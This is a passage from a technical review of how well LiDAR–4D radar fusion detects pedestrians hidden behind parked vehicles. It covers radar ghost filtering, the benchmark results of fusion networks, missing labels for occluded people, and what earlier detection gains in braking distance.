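The check is therefore missing where it is most needed, because people about to step out from behind parked cars are so rare that false alarms can far outnumber correct ones. Suppose one parked car in 10,000 hides such a person, and the radar detects half of these people but gives a false alarm at 1% of parked cars. In passing 10,000 parked cars, the vehicle would get about 100 false alarms and, on average, half a correct one, so about one alarm in 200 would be correct.

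Some filters treat any radar detection behind an obstacle as a ghost. A radar processing example from the software company MathWorks checks whether a tracked vehicle blocks the line of sight to each detection. It uses only confirmed tracks so that the filter does not remove too many detections. Kraus, Scheiner and colleagues (*The Radar Ghost Dataset*, 2021) criticise a similar rule based on LiDAR because it misses ghosts that are not behind any obstacle.

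For hidden people, discarding a real detection is more dangerous than accepting a false one. Kraus and colleagues point out that a signal bouncing off the road beneath a vehicle appears almost exactly where the hidden object is, so a filter that deletes everything behind a parked van would delete a correct detection of a child hidden there.

### How well software recognises ghosts

*Using Machine Learning to Detect Ghost Images in Automotive Radar* (2020), by the same group, was an early attempt to recognise ghosts from radar alone. It used recordings from Scheiner and colleagues' experiment with hidden pedestrians and cyclists. A neural network labelled each radar point as a real road user, a ghost or background.

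The network found 56% of the ghost points. Of the points it labelled as ghosts, 53% were ghosts and 11% belonged to real pedestrians or cyclists, so deleting every point with that label would also have deleted some points from real people. A version trained only on ghosts and background found 73% of the ghost points, but 17% of the points it labelled as ghosts belonged to real road users.

The Radar Ghost Dataset followed in 2021, with 111 sequences from 21 scenarios. Annotators labelled about 100,000 ghost points and 600,000 points on real objects by hand. When Kraus and colleagues trained detectors without ghost labels, ghosts caused roughly 40% to 60% of the false detections.

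That share is probably higher than in ordinary driving, because each pedestrian or cyclist moved near a reflecting surface and the car stood still to make the reflections last longer. In the 2020 study, ghosts made up only 8% of the points that the simplest model wrongly classified as road users. But that study counted single points rather than whole objects, and labelled only ghosts whose signal had bounced off the reflecting surface on both the way out and the way back.

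The most troublesome ghosts came from signals that bounced off the wall on the way out and returned directly from the person. These ghosts appeared behind the real person along the same line of sight and caused over a third of one detector's false detections. Many of them may matter little for braking, because the car should already be responding to the real person in front of them.

Signals that bounce off the wall on the way out and on the way back matter more for safety because they can come from someone with no direct line of sight to the radar. They were also the hardest to recognise, with an average precision (AP) of about 30 for most models, compared with about 55 when the researchers merged all types of ghost into one class. Training the detectors to recognise ghosts also lowered AP for real pedestrians and cyclists, from 87 to 80 with one detector and from 87 to 78 with the other.

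Newer methods are better at removing ghosts, but some could miss the same kind of ghost. Kweon and Monga (2026), in *Target Induced Angle Grid Regularized Estimation for Ghost Identification in Automotive Radar*, estimate the angles at which a signal leaves the radar and returns to it. A mismatch indicates a ghost. Their method estimated these angles better than an earlier one, particularly with weak signals, but only in numerical experiments. If a signal bounces off the same wall on the way out and back, the two angles match, so this check would not catch the ghost.

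*CORENet* (2025) uses LiDAR during training to teach a 4D radar detector which points are noise, and reports a 7% to 18% improvement in mean accuracy. This could work well for visible objects, but if the training treats a radar point as noise because the LiDAR has no points nearby, the network will also learn to discard radar returns from hidden people.

Correcting ghost points is safer for hidden road users than deleting them. *Ghost Points Matter* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes software that does this for a fixed radar in road tunnels, tracing each ghost point back to where the vehicle must have been on the road. The F1 score averaged 93.7% in controlled tests and stayed above 91% when a truck completely hid a car. In real traffic, it was 91.5%.

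These scores are much better than those of the earlier classifiers, but the task is easier because the software has an accurate model of the tunnel and treats any point outside the lanes as a ghost. On a city street, points outside the lanes may be people on the pavement, and the reflecting surfaces change every few metres.

Bannur and colleagues found that about 1% of raw radar detections were more than 15 metres from any LiDAR point, which gives a rough idea of how common large errors are. Some of these detections recurred in nearly the same place over consecutive frames, so a tracker might reinforce the false objects instead of filtering them out.

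The 1% figure could be too high or too low. The ten largest errors were for detections 235 to 278 metres away, beyond the radar's stated range of 200 metres, where the LiDAR may have missed real objects. Bannur and colleagues also applied none of the filtering that a production car would use. But they report a 99th-percentile error of 43 metres, which would mean that more than 1% of detections were over 15 metres off.

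LiDAR produces ghosts too, mainly from glass and other reflective surfaces. *Ghost-FWL* (2026) removes them by using the full intensity profile of each returning pulse instead of only its peaks. Its filter cut the rate at which ghosts were mistaken for pedestrians from 67.9% to 1.34%.

The mirror image of a pedestrian in a flat shop window appears in the same place to every sensor that receives the reflection, so a LiDAR and a radar could both report the same ghost object. A rule that accepts any object both sensors detect would then accept the ghost, which weakens the case for trusting two sensors whenever they agree.

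### Needless braking and sensor faults

Ghosts are only one cause of needless braking. Conventional radar measures height poorly or not at all, so it can mistake a bridge or an overhead sign for an obstacle. Scholtes and Eckstein also list drink cans, metal plates and guard rails among the causes of false detections.

A 2019 analysis of driving data by comma.ai, which makes driver-assistance systems, found ten cases in which automatic emergency braking activated without the driver intervening. Overhead structures triggered two of these, and a plastic container and a metal plate on the road triggered two more. Ten cases are too few to establish how often needless braking happens, and the analysis covers older production cars, not vehicles that combine LiDAR with 4D radar.

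Manufacturers have often reduced needless braking by ignoring radar detections of stationary objects, especially objects the radar has not previously tracked in motion. This makes missed detections more likely. Volvo's adaptive cruise control, for example, could not detect slow or stationary vehicles, according to its manual.

Standard tests may not show how well a system balances missed objects against false alarms. Euro NCAP's 2019 protocol for car-to-car emergency braking required a clear area of 3 metres on each side of the test vehicle and 30 metres ahead. The clear area makes tests repeatable but removes many of the surfaces that cause false detections.

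A complete sensor failure is easier to handle than occlusion if the car detects the failure. *CATS* (2025), a framework for vehicles that share sensor data, cites a 10% failure rate for LiDAR over ten years and assumes that detecting a faulty sensor takes 250 seconds. On those figures, the average car would drive with an undetected LiDAR failure for about 25 seconds in ten years. It might spend longer than that beside parked vehicles on a single trip across town. Smaller faults, such as a slight misalignment, could go undetected for much longer.

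### Does disagreement between sensors reduce safety?

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and relies on cameras for automated driving. Teslarati reports that in August 2025, Uber's chief executive argued for combining cameras, radar and LiDAR. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, responded that "Lidar and radar reduce safety due to sensor contention". He asked which sensor takes precedence when they disagree, and said Tesla had turned off its radars to make its cars safer.

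Electrek's *Elon Musk is lying about Tesla's self-driving* (2025) quotes the statement in full, along with private messages from 2021 that complicate it. In them, Musk wrote that radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio, but also that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", though he said no such radar existed. His objection in 2021 was therefore partly to the quality of the radar, which has since improved.

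Developers that use several sensors disagree with Musk. *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model* (Mathews, 2025) reports that Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard engineering, considers LiDAR and radar important to safety "under all conditions". This is the company's position, not a measurement.

Electrek also quotes a more technical reply from Amir Husain, an AI entrepreneur, who argued that every sensor has some error and that combining sensors produces a better estimate than any one can give alone. For example, if a LiDAR locates a pedestrian with a typical error of 0.2 metres and a radar does so with an independent error of 0.5 metres, the best weighted average of the two positions has a typical error of about 0.19 metres.

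The averaging argument is right about noise, but it does not fully answer Musk's objection. Averaging works when both sensors measure the same pedestrian. If the radar reports a pedestrian and the LiDAR reports empty road, averaging does not help, and the car has to decide whether anyone is there. Electrek itself accepts that badly fused data can add noise.

Paek and Kong's experiment with damaged sensors, in *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space*, comes closer to testing the objection. They trained one network to work with any combination of camera, LiDAR and 4D radar and to give less weight to sensors that seem degraded. The table shows AP for detecting cars on the K-Radar dataset.

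| Sensors in use | AP |
|---|---|
| Radar | 47.3 |
| LiDAR | 73.0 |
| LiDAR and radar | 77.3 |
| LiDAR and radar, plus a damaged camera | 77.6 |
| Camera and radar | 52.7 |
| Camera and radar, plus a damaged LiDAR | 58.9 |
| All three, undamaged | 79.3 |

Conflicting data does not always make detection worse. The network did slightly better with a damaged camera than with no camera, and clearly better with a damaged LiDAR than with no LiDAR. The results for buses and trucks followed the same pattern.

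Adding radar to LiDAR raised average precision for cars from 54.5 to 65.4 in heavy snow, but only from 73.0 to 77.7 in normal weather. Snow affects the two sensors differently, so redundancy helps more in snow than when a parked van blocks the view.

Paek and Kong prepared their network for missing sensors, and an unprepared network might perform much worse. A damaged sensor may also be easier to recognise than a convincing ghost from a working radar. The experiment therefore shows that disagreement between sensors does not have to reduce safety, but it does not show how well the network would handle ghosts or hidden pedestrians.

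When radar detects something behind a van and LiDAR does not, the two sensors often don't disagree, because the van can block the LiDAR's view. A system creates a conflict only if it treats the missing LiDAR detection as evidence against the radar detection.

The car still has to decide how far to trust a radar detection that may be wrong 199 times out of 200. It could slow down gently when only the radar detects someone behind the van, and save emergency braking for when another sensor confirms the detection. Most false alarms would then do much less harm.

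## Learned fusion networks and what their benchmarks measure

Most recent detectors that combine LiDAR with 4D radar use a neural network that learns how much weight to give each sensor. Engineers train the network on recordings in which people have drawn boxes around road users, adjusting its parameters until the boxes it predicts match. Many of the numbers used to support the claim that fusion reduces missed detections are these networks' benchmark scores. But the scores also depend on which objects the recordings contain and whether the people who drew the boxes could see them.

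### L4DR from input to output

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *L4DR*, describe one such network in detail. It builds on PointPillars, a detector that divides the ground into square cells and summarises the points above each one. L4DR works in five steps:

1. A small network estimates how likely each radar point is to belong to a road user, and the software deletes points that score below 0.2.
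2. The software describes each remaining point by its position and by what the sensor measured there, which is reflectance for LiDAR, and radial velocity and strength of reflection for radar. If a cell contains points from both sensors, each LiDAR point also receives the average radar values for that cell, and each radar point receives the average LiDAR reflectance.
3. Three parallel branches turn the points into features on a map seen from above. One branch processes LiDAR, one processes radar and one processes both together.
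4. Gates weight the LiDAR and radar features at each place on the map.
5. The final layers combine the weighted features and output boxes, each with a class and a confidence score.

A gate multiplies a feature by a number between 0 and 1:

gated feature = feature × σ(g)

Here g comes from the branch that processes both sensors together, and the function σ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. LiDAR and radar have separate gates. If fog has spoiled the LiDAR data in one part of the scene, the network can set the LiDAR gate there to 0.1 and the radar gate to 0.9.

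The gates help most when the LiDAR data is poor. In tests by Huang and colleagues, using gates rather than just placing the two sensors' features side by side raised mAP from 77.9 to 79.8 in clear conditions and from 17.7 to 28.8 in the densest simulated fog.

Because the gates vary from place to place, the network could in principle also rely on radar for the area behind a parked van, but the noise filter in step 1 may already have deleted the return. At the 0.2 threshold, the filter removes about 95% of the noise but also 22% of the points that belong to road users. A threshold of 0.5 would remove 34% of those points. Huang and colleagues kept the threshold low because losing points on road users harms detection more than leaving some noise in.

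Losing one in five radar returns may not matter for a visible pedestrian, who often produces several, but a hidden pedestrian may produce only one. The filter is also meant to remove indirect returns, because Huang and colleagues blame them for much of the noise in 4D radar data, so it probably deletes more than 22% of the returns from hidden people.

### Borrowing shape from neighbouring cells

In L4DR's second step, the sensors share information only if their points fall in the same cell, and about half of the cells with a radar return contain no LiDAR point. ESAFusion, which Ma and colleagues presented in September 2026, keeps much of L4DR's design but lets a radar cell without LiDAR points borrow shape information from the eight cells around it. It weights each neighbouring LiDAR cell by

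1 / (1 + d²) × exp(−h² / 2s²)

where d is the distance between the two cells, h is the difference between the average heights of their points, and s is 0.75 metres. The height factor cannot fall below a set minimum. The network also borrows less when it doubts that the radar points belong to a road user.

Suppose a child's head and one shoulder show past the end of a van 20 metres away. The LiDAR points on the child fall in one cell, but if cells are 16 cm wide, an error of half a degree in the radar's angle can put the radar return in the next. L4DR would not combine the two readings at this stage. ESAFusion would, so the radar return would have a hint of a human shape as well as a velocity.

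The weakness is that the neighbouring cells may contain the van. If the van's points average 0.4 metres higher than the child's radar return, the height factor is still 0.87, so the network would borrow the van's shape almost as readily as the child's. Extending the search to five by five cells lowered the overall score. Ma and colleagues suggest that the larger area brought in shapes from the background or adjacent objects. When the child is fully hidden, any LiDAR points close enough to borrow from belong to something else.

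Borrowing from neighbours raised mAP by about one point on View-of-Delft. ESAFusion's advantage was greatest beyond 40 metres, where its mAP was 3.4 points higher than L4DR's and 5.0 points higher than that of SVEFusion, another 2026 fusion network. Within 20 metres, it scored slightly lower than SVEFusion, by one point for pedestrians. Like the long-range results for FMCW LiDAR, these results are only indirect evidence about partly hidden objects.

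Another of ESAFusion's rules may matter more for hidden people. It weakens the radar features only where the radar points look unreliable and the LiDAR has readings nearby. Where the LiDAR has no readings, it leaves the radar features unchanged to avoid suppressing real but sparse returns. That is right for the space behind a van, although LiDAR points on the van could count as nearby readings for a child standing close to it. Ma and colleagues did not test this rule separately.

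### How much of the gain comes from radar

Palffy, Pool and colleagues (2022) introduced the View-of-Delft dataset in *Multi-class Road User Detection with 3+1D Radar*. Its 8,693 frames contain 123,106 labelled boxes. Researchers usually train on 5,139 frames and report scores on another 1,296. They give one score for everything the camera covers up to 50 metres away, and a second for the driving corridor, which extends 25 metres ahead and 4 metres to each side.

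The table combines the results that Ma and colleagues list with those for ELMAR and *MutualForce*. All are average precision (AP) or its mean.

| Detector | Sensors | mAP, whole area | Pedestrians, whole area | Pedestrians, driving corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | LiDAR | 64.7 | 55.7 | 67.9 |
| Voxel Mamba | LiDAR | 69.0 | 65.3 | 78.1 |
| InterFusion | LiDAR and radar | 69.8 | 64.5 | 72.0 |
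| MutualForce | LiDAR and radar | 71.8 | 66.3 | 76.8 |
| L4DR | LiDAR and radar | 72.7 | 66.2 | 76.1 |
| CM-FA | LiDAR and radar | 73.8 | 68.0 | 80.8 |
| SVEFusion | LiDAR and radar | 74.6 | 67.9 | 79.4 |
| ESAFusion | LiDAR and radar | 74.6 | 69.2 | 78.6 |
| ELMAR | LiDAR and radar | 74.9 | 69.3 | 81.4 |

ELMAR scores 74.89 mAP, 10.2 points higher than PointPillars with LiDAR alone but only 1.1 points higher than CM-FA, an earlier fusion network. ESAFusion scores 9.9 points higher than PointPillars and 0.05 points higher than SVEFusion. Ma and colleagues report the highest mAP among the methods they compare, but they leave out ELMAR, which scores 0.3 points higher across the whole area.

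Differences this small are weak evidence that one detector is better than another. The tables give one score per detector, with no range, and researchers choose settings on the same 1,296 frames they use for scoring. On a related version of the benchmark, changing only the thresholds of L4DR's noise filter varied its mAP from 73.6 to 79.8.

The gain over LiDAR also depends heavily on which LiDAR detector researchers choose for comparison. PointPillars dates from 2019. Voxel Mamba, a 2024 detector that uses only LiDAR, improves on it by 10.2 points for pedestrians in the driving corridor, the part of the scene that matters most for a child stepping out. L4DR, which adds radar, improves on PointPillars by 8.2 points, and ESAFusion is slightly ahead of Voxel Mamba. ELMAR leads Voxel Mamba by 3.2 points, so radar may well add something, but much less than the comparison with PointPillars suggests.

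L4DR and ESAFusion also receive five accumulated radar scans, while the LiDAR-only PointPillars receives a single LiDAR scan. Part of their advantage may come from the earlier radar scans, and there are no earlier scans of a pedestrian who has just appeared.

Adding radar can even make detection worse. Without its two main modules, MutualForce simply joins the LiDAR and radar features, and its mAP is 59.8, about five points lower than PointPillars with LiDAR alone. The modules raise mAP by 12.0 points, but the complete network is only 7.0 points better than LiDAR alone.

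### Results in fog

Huang and colleagues report their largest gains in simulated fog. They added fog to View-of-Delft's LiDAR data at four densities and left the radar data unchanged. The table shows mAP for objects of moderate difficulty, calculated from the class scores in three papers. It includes RTNH, a network that here uses only radar, and REL, a fusion network that Tong, Liu and colleagues designed for badly degraded LiDAR data (*Towards Accurate 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather*, 2026).

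| Detector | Sensors | No fog | Densest fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | LiDAR | 70.3 | 8.9 |
| RTNH | Radar | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| InterFusion | LiDAR and radar | 74.3 | 14.6 |
| L4DR | LiDAR and radar | 79.8 | 28.9 |
| ESAFusion | LiDAR and radar | 80.6 | 34.2 |
| REL | LiDAR and radar | 79.2 | 57.6 |

In the densest fog, L4DR's mAP is 20.0 points higher than that of LiDAR alone and 14.3 points higher than InterFusion's. Without fog, the margins are 9.5 and 5.5 points.

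Results from simulated fog provide little evidence about detection under occlusion, because the fog leaves the radar's direct line of sight to pedestrians intact, while a parked van can block it.

The densest fog shows how well fusion networks perform when the LiDAR provides almost nothing, as is also the case behind a van. In that fog, L4DR and ESAFusion both score lower than radar alone. A network that weighted its sensors perfectly would never do worse than its better sensor, so their gates evidently give the radar too little weight. Tong and colleagues attribute L4DR's low score to poor LiDAR data harming the fused result. The same failure could occur when a radar return comes from behind a van, where the LiDAR has no points.

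REL avoids most of this problem by using radar to create virtual LiDAR points. For each cell with a radar return, the network predicts where a LiDAR point should be and what features it should have, then refines the prediction using nearby real LiDAR points. REL keeps a virtual point even if its cell contains no real ones, so a radar return from a hidden pedestrian could be preserved. However, the nearest real points used to refine it would probably belong to the van. Tong and colleagues tested REL only in different kinds of weather.

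### Results on K-Radar

K-Radar includes data recorded in real bad weather. According to *4DR P2T* (2025), it has about 35,000 frames and 93,300 labelled objects from 58 driving scenes, in conditions from clear skies to heavy snow. However, the K-Radar scores for L4DR and REL cover only cars, buses and trucks, so they provide no direct evidence about pedestrians, hidden or visible.

The table gives AP for cars at two overlap thresholds.

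| Detector | Sensors | 50% overlap | 30% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTNH | Radar | 14.1 | 37.4 |
| PointPillars | LiDAR | 22.4 | 47.3 |
| RTNH | LiDAR | 37.8 | 72.7 |
| InterFusion | LiDAR and radar | 17.5 | 53.0 |
| 3D-LRF | LiDAR and radar | 45.2 | 74.8 |
| L4DR | LiDAR and radar | 53.5 | 78.0 |
| REL | LiDAR and radar | 54.5 | not given |

At the stricter threshold, L4DR gains 15.7 points over the better LiDAR detector and 8.3 over 3D-LRF, an earlier fusion network. At the looser threshold, those gains shrink to 5.3 and 3.2 points. Much of L4DR's advantage therefore comes from placing boxes more accurately around cars that the other detectors also find. This accuracy helps with path planning but matters less for emergency braking.

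The main results table for L4DR makes radar look much better than it is, because it scores radar at a looser threshold than LiDAR. It lists radar alone at 37.4 and LiDAR at 37.8. The appendix gives results at both thresholds.

Scores on K-Radar also depend strongly on the choice of scenes. L4DR scores 73.2 in fog but 53.0 in normal weather. Huang and colleagues explain that the labelled cars in the bad-weather scenes are easier to detect, partly because more of them are close.

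### Results by difficulty and by occlusion

Scores split by occlusion would be much more informative, but few papers report them. Huang and colleagues split their results by weather and difficulty, and Ma and colleagues also split theirs by distance. Peng and colleagues say ELMAR handles dense occlusion better than earlier methods, but they support this with example images. *MutualForce* credits one of its modules with separating occluded objects, and cites higher overall AP for cars and pedestrians as evidence.

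The KITTI dataset's difficulty groups are the nearest substitute for a separate score on hidden road users. They reflect how much of an object is hidden, how tall it appears in the image and how much of it the image edge cuts off. A pedestrian can therefore be in the hard group because they are far away and appear small. Each harder group also includes the easier objects, so many pedestrians in the hard score are plainly visible.

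The table shows AP for pedestrians on View-of-Delft without fog.

| Detector | Easy | Moderate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars, LiDAR alone | 62.7 | 58.4 | 53.4 |
| InterFusion | 73.7 | 70.1 | 64.7 |
| 3D-LRF | 69.0 | 67.9 | 62.7 |
| L4DR | 74.4 | 72.3 | 65.7 |
| REL | 74.2 | 70.4 | 65.1 |
| ESAFusion | 78.7 | 74.4 | 68.3 |

If radar helped most with pedestrians who are hard to see, the gain over LiDAR alone should grow with difficulty. L4DR gains 11.7 points in the easy group, then 13.9 and 12.3 in the two harder groups. ESAFusion gains 16.0, 16.0 and 14.9 in the same order. Only 3D-LRF gains clearly more in both harder groups than in the easy one.

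On Astyx, a small dataset recorded with a coarser LiDAR, ESAFusion's gain over the best LiDAR-only detector rises as expected, from 5.8 points for easy cars to 7.9 and 8.3 for the harder groups. But the validation set has only 136 frames, and the scores cover only cars.

*Robust Occluded Object Detection in Multimodal Autonomous Driving* (Li and Singh, 2026), a related study, splits its results by occlusion. It presents FAOD, a detector that uses a camera, LiDAR and, optionally, radar or infrared. FAOD estimates how much of each object is hidden. Where one sensor's view is poor, it fills in the missing features from a sensor with a better view.

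Li and Singh group objects by visibility, combining the share of an object's pixels visible to the camera with the share of expected LiDAR points that arrive. The table gives mAP on nuScenes.

| Share of the object visible | FAOD | Best of four other detectors |
|---|---|---|
| 75% or more | 71.0 | 70.0 |
| 25% to 75% | 63.0 | 58.0 |
| Under 25% | 53.0 | 46.0 |

FAOD's advantage grows from 1 point for mostly visible objects to 7 for heavily hidden ones. The abstract reports an 8.75-point improvement for heavily hidden objects, but this is over the average of the other detectors. FAOD still scores 18 points lower on heavily hidden objects than on mostly visible ones.

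Very little of the gain seems to come from radar. Li and Singh switched off one sensor at a time and measured how many points FAOD lost.

| Sensor switched off | All objects | Under 25% visible |
|---|---|---|
| Radar or infrared | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Camera | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| LiDAR | 12.7 | 18.9 |

For heavily hidden objects, LiDAR contributed about 17 times as much as the radar or infrared input. Detectors normally delete a box that overlaps a more confident one, which can remove a correctly detected person who is partly behind someone else. FAOD deletes such boxes less readily when it estimates that the object is heavily hidden. This change gained 1.2 points for heavily hidden objects, about as much as adding the radar or infrared input.

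This is the most direct evidence here on radar and occlusion, and it is discouraging, but it is not conclusive for 4D radar. The radars in nuScenes have low resolution and do not measure vertical angle. FAOD analyses single frames, so it cannot build up weak returns over time. In addition, switching off a sensor measures how much a trained network relies on it, and a network trained without radar might lose more or less performance.

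The occlusion groups also do not separate people who are just visible from people who are fully hidden. The definition of heavy occlusion varies between datasets. *Pedestrian Occlusion Level Classification Using Keypoint Detection and 2D Body* (Gilroy, 2021) lists it as 35% to 75% hidden in CityPersons and more than 80% hidden in EuroCity Persons. A pedestrian who is 60% hidden therefore counts as heavily occluded in CityPersons but partially occluded in EuroCity Persons and in FAOD's grouping.

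### People missing from the labels

Labels can be wrong for people who are fully hidden. *NVRadarNet* (2022) explains that radar points are so sparse that people find it practically impossible to pick out vehicles from them. Its labellers therefore drew boxes on LiDAR data, and software transferred the boxes to the radar data. *RTNH+* (2023), a study of radar detection on K-Radar, reports that most 4D radar datasets take their reference boxes from LiDAR. If a van hides a child from the LiDAR, the labeller cannot see the child in the data and so draws no box.

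If a hidden child has no label, a correct radar detection of that child counts as a false alarm. Suppose a test contains 120 pedestrians, of whom 20 are fully hidden and have no label. Detector A finds 80 of the 100 labelled pedestrians and gives 5 false alarms. Detector B does the same but also finds 10 of the hidden pedestrians, which count as 10 more false alarms.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
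|---|---|---|
| Recall according to the labels | 80% | 80% |
| Precision according to the labels | 94% | 84% |
| True recall | 67% | 75% |
| True precision | 94% | 95% |

Detector B is better on both true measures, but the benchmark would rank it lower.

Missing labels also affect training. The loss function penalises a network for every box it outputs where no label exists, so the network learns to ignore the returns that led to the box. L4DR's noise filter probably learns to do the same at an earlier stage. If it treats radar points outside the labelled boxes as background, every return from an unlabelled child trains it to delete similar returns.

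*RTNH+* measured the opposite error. In K-Radar, 25.58% of the labels belong to objects that were visible to the LiDAR on the roof but not to the radar near the bumper. Training a radar detector on these labels teaches it to report objects where it has no signal, which can cause false alarms. *RTNH+* provides revised labels that mark such objects. K-Radar can be used to measure how often the LiDAR sees past something that blocks the radar, but not how often the radar detects someone the LiDAR misses, because objects that only the radar detected have no boxes.

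Automatic labelling could make this harder to correct. *Efficient 4D Radar Data Auto-labeling Method using LiDAR-based Object Detection Network* (2024) used a LiDAR detector to label K-Radar's training data. A radar detector trained on these labels performed about as well as one trained on manual labels. This saves much manual labelling for visible cars, but the radar detector receives no labelled examples of objects that the LiDAR detector missed.

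*RadarGSOcc* (October 2026) also used a LiDAR-based model to create new K-Radar labels, this time for small blocks of space. It then corrected them with the dataset's existing boxes, which more than doubled the number of blocks labelled as moving objects in the training data. A manual check of 525 sampled blocks found 91.8% correct. The check covered only blocks labelled as occupied, so it could not reveal hidden people missing from the labels.

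At least one dataset, *TJ4DRadSet* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2022), includes labels for occluded objects that had few LiDAR points but appeared in the radar data through indirect returns. Zheng and colleagues labelled its 7,757 frames from Suzhou, China, mainly using LiDAR and camera images. The labels also record occlusion, so researchers could use the dataset to score LiDAR-radar networks at each occlusion level. Zheng and colleagues tested the sensors only separately. Within 50 metres, AP for pedestrians was 56.1 with LiDAR and 27.6 with radar.

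Even these labels may leave out people who returned no LiDAR points at all. Scheiner and colleagues solved that problem by giving each hidden person a positioning device, which works for staged scenes but not for ordinary traffic. In ordinary recordings, labellers could trace a child's path backwards from the frame in which the child steps out, although they would have to guess where the child had been standing. A benchmark could also exclude unlabelled detections in hidden areas from the score, so that detectors are not penalised for finding someone the labeller could not see.

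## What earlier detection gains in braking, compared with slower driving

Detecting a pedestrian protects them only if the car then slows down enough before reaching them, which benchmark detection scores don't measure. At 50 km/h, a car travels 1.4 metres every tenth of a second, and it keeps moving at that speed while the sensors finish a scan, the software selects a response and the brakes build up pressure.

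### From the first reading to full braking

With a LiDAR that scans ten times a second, up to 0.1 seconds can pass before a beam reaches a pedestrian who has just stepped out. The software then has to process the scan, detect the pedestrian and choose a response. *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (He and Shi, 2025) reports that these stages took 522 milliseconds on average, and more than 1,037 milliseconds in the slowest 1% of cases, on a full-size automated vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels about 7 metres in the average time and over 14 metres in the slowest cases.

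Passing data between programs took 369 milliseconds of Autoware's average delay of 522 milliseconds. He and Shi estimate that faster data transfer would cut the average delay to 290 milliseconds, although they installed it in only one module and calculated the rest. That 0.23-second saving is almost as large as the 0.26-second lead that Palffy and colleagues gained over a camera by adding radar and an occlusion map. Autoware is also not especially fast. *AutoCast* (2021), a system for vehicles that share sensor data, needs only about 80 milliseconds for perception and planning.

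The brakes add their own delay. *Experimental Investigation and Performance Evaluation of Automated Emergency Braking (AEB) Systems* (2025) puts the response time of hydraulic disc brakes at 0.2 to 0.4 seconds.

Taylor (2024), in *Brake Response Times of Advanced Emergency Braking Systems*, tested ten production cars on a dry track. A pedestrian dummy walked out from behind a fence at 5 km/h while a car approached at 32 or 48 km/h. The cars took a median of 1.17 seconds to reach full braking after half of the dummy became visible, and 80% of the results fell between 0.88 and 1.50 seconds. When full braking began, the cars had typically slowed by only about 3 km/h.

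None of these cars had LiDAR. Seven used a camera and radar and three used a camera alone, and Taylor found no trend between the two groups. The differences between models were much larger than 0.26 seconds. The BMW iX averaged about 0.87 seconds, while the Volkswagen Golf averaged between 1.45 and 1.90 seconds, depending on the scenario. The Golf also did not brake at all in nearly half its tests, but only one Golf was tested, and it may have had a fault such as poor calibration.

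Some of the delay may be deliberate. Taylor points out that a system might wait to brake until only full braking can prevent a collision, and the tests gave slower cars more time by moving the fence further from their path. But the typical pedestrian in the German crash data comes into view 1.5 metres from the car's path and enters it about 0.8 seconds later. A car that needs 1.17 seconds to reach full braking would not have reached it by then, even if it detected the pedestrian 0.26 seconds sooner.

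### How much 0.26 seconds is worth

If a car travelling at speed v brakes at a constant rate a, with distance d left, it hits the pedestrian at a speed of

√(v² − 2ad)

A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant deceleration a stops within distance d if 2ad is at least v². López Rosado, Chien and colleagues (2016) developed an analytical model that predicts crash speeds and stopping distances in pedestrian emergency braking, and validated it with tests of two cars.

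If a car travelling at 50 km/h on a dry road starts full braking 10 metres from a pedestrian, it needs 12.1 metres to stop, assuming a deceleration of 8 m/s², and hits the pedestrian at about 21 km/h. Braking 0.26 seconds earlier gives the car another 3.6 metres, so it stops with 1.6 metres to spare. At 40 km/h, the car needs only 7.7 metres and stops in time even if it starts braking 10 metres away.

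The table also includes a wet road, with an assumed deceleration of 5 m/s², and a system that waits for extra frames before it accepts the early detection. Each extra frame adds a delay of 0.1 seconds.

| Case | Distance left | Impact speed, dry | Impact speed, wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 10.0 m | 21 km/h | 35 km/h |
| 50 km/h, detected 0.26 s earlier | 13.6 m | stops | 27 km/h |
| The same, one extra frame | 12.2 m | stops | 30 km/h |
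| The same, two extra frames | 10.8 m | 16 km/h | 33 km/h |
| The same, three extra frames | 9.4 m | 23 km/h | 36 km/h |
| 40 km/h | 10.0 m | stops | 17 km/h |
| 40 km/h, detected 0.26 s earlier | 12.9 m | stops | stops |

Two extra frames of confirmation use up most of the 0.26-second lead, and three make the car brake later than it would have without radar. The lead is unchanged if the system waits equally long for every detection, but a cautious designer would probably require more confirmation for a faint return from behind a van than for a pedestrian in plain view. The lead is also measured from the moment the average estimated probability of a pedestrian passed 0.5, which is a low threshold for emergency braking.

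The dry-road result is sensitive to the exact lead. The car needs a lead of 0.15 seconds to avoid the collision. Palffy and colleagues gained only 0.12 seconds for road users behind vans, which would lower the impact speed to 9 km/h but not prevent a collision. Their car averaged 14 km/h, so the lead could be different at 50 km/h.

On the wet road, driving at 40 km/h reduces the impact speed more than the earlier detection does, and only the two together prevent the collision. The table understates the benefit of driving slower, because both cars in it start braking 10 metres from the pedestrian. If the pedestrian appears at the same distance from each car and each takes half a second to respond, the slower car starts braking 1.4 metres farther away.

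### Slowing down before the system is sure

An early detection can help even if it is too uncertain to justify emergency braking. Suppose a radar return suggests that someone is behind the van one second before the car would otherwise start braking fully. One second is within the range of lead times that Kim and colleagues measured with reflected signals, probably from a parked test car. If the car brakes gently at 2 m/s² during that second, it slows from 50 to 43 km/h and is 11 metres from the pedestrian instead of 10 when full braking starts. On a dry road, it then stops with about 2 metres to spare. On a wet road, it hits the pedestrian at 20 km/h instead of 35.

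If nobody is there, the car can regain its speed over the next two seconds at 1 m/s² and loses about 0.2 seconds in total. At the earlier illustrative rate of one false alarm per 100 parked cars, a car passing 10,000 parked cars, or roughly 60 kilometres of kerb, would lose about 22 seconds. Passengers and following drivers might mind the repeated slowing more than the lost time. Full braking would be much worse, because one second of it takes 29 km/h off the speed and a driver close behind may not react in time.

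*Empirical Study of the Braking Performance of Pedestrian Autonomous Emergency Braking (P-AEB)* found that most of the vehicles it examined braked in two phases, the first one gradual, but performance varied widely. A 2019 Volvo XC40 hit the pedestrian dummy in 2 of 32 tests, while a 2018 BMW X1 hit it in every valid test.

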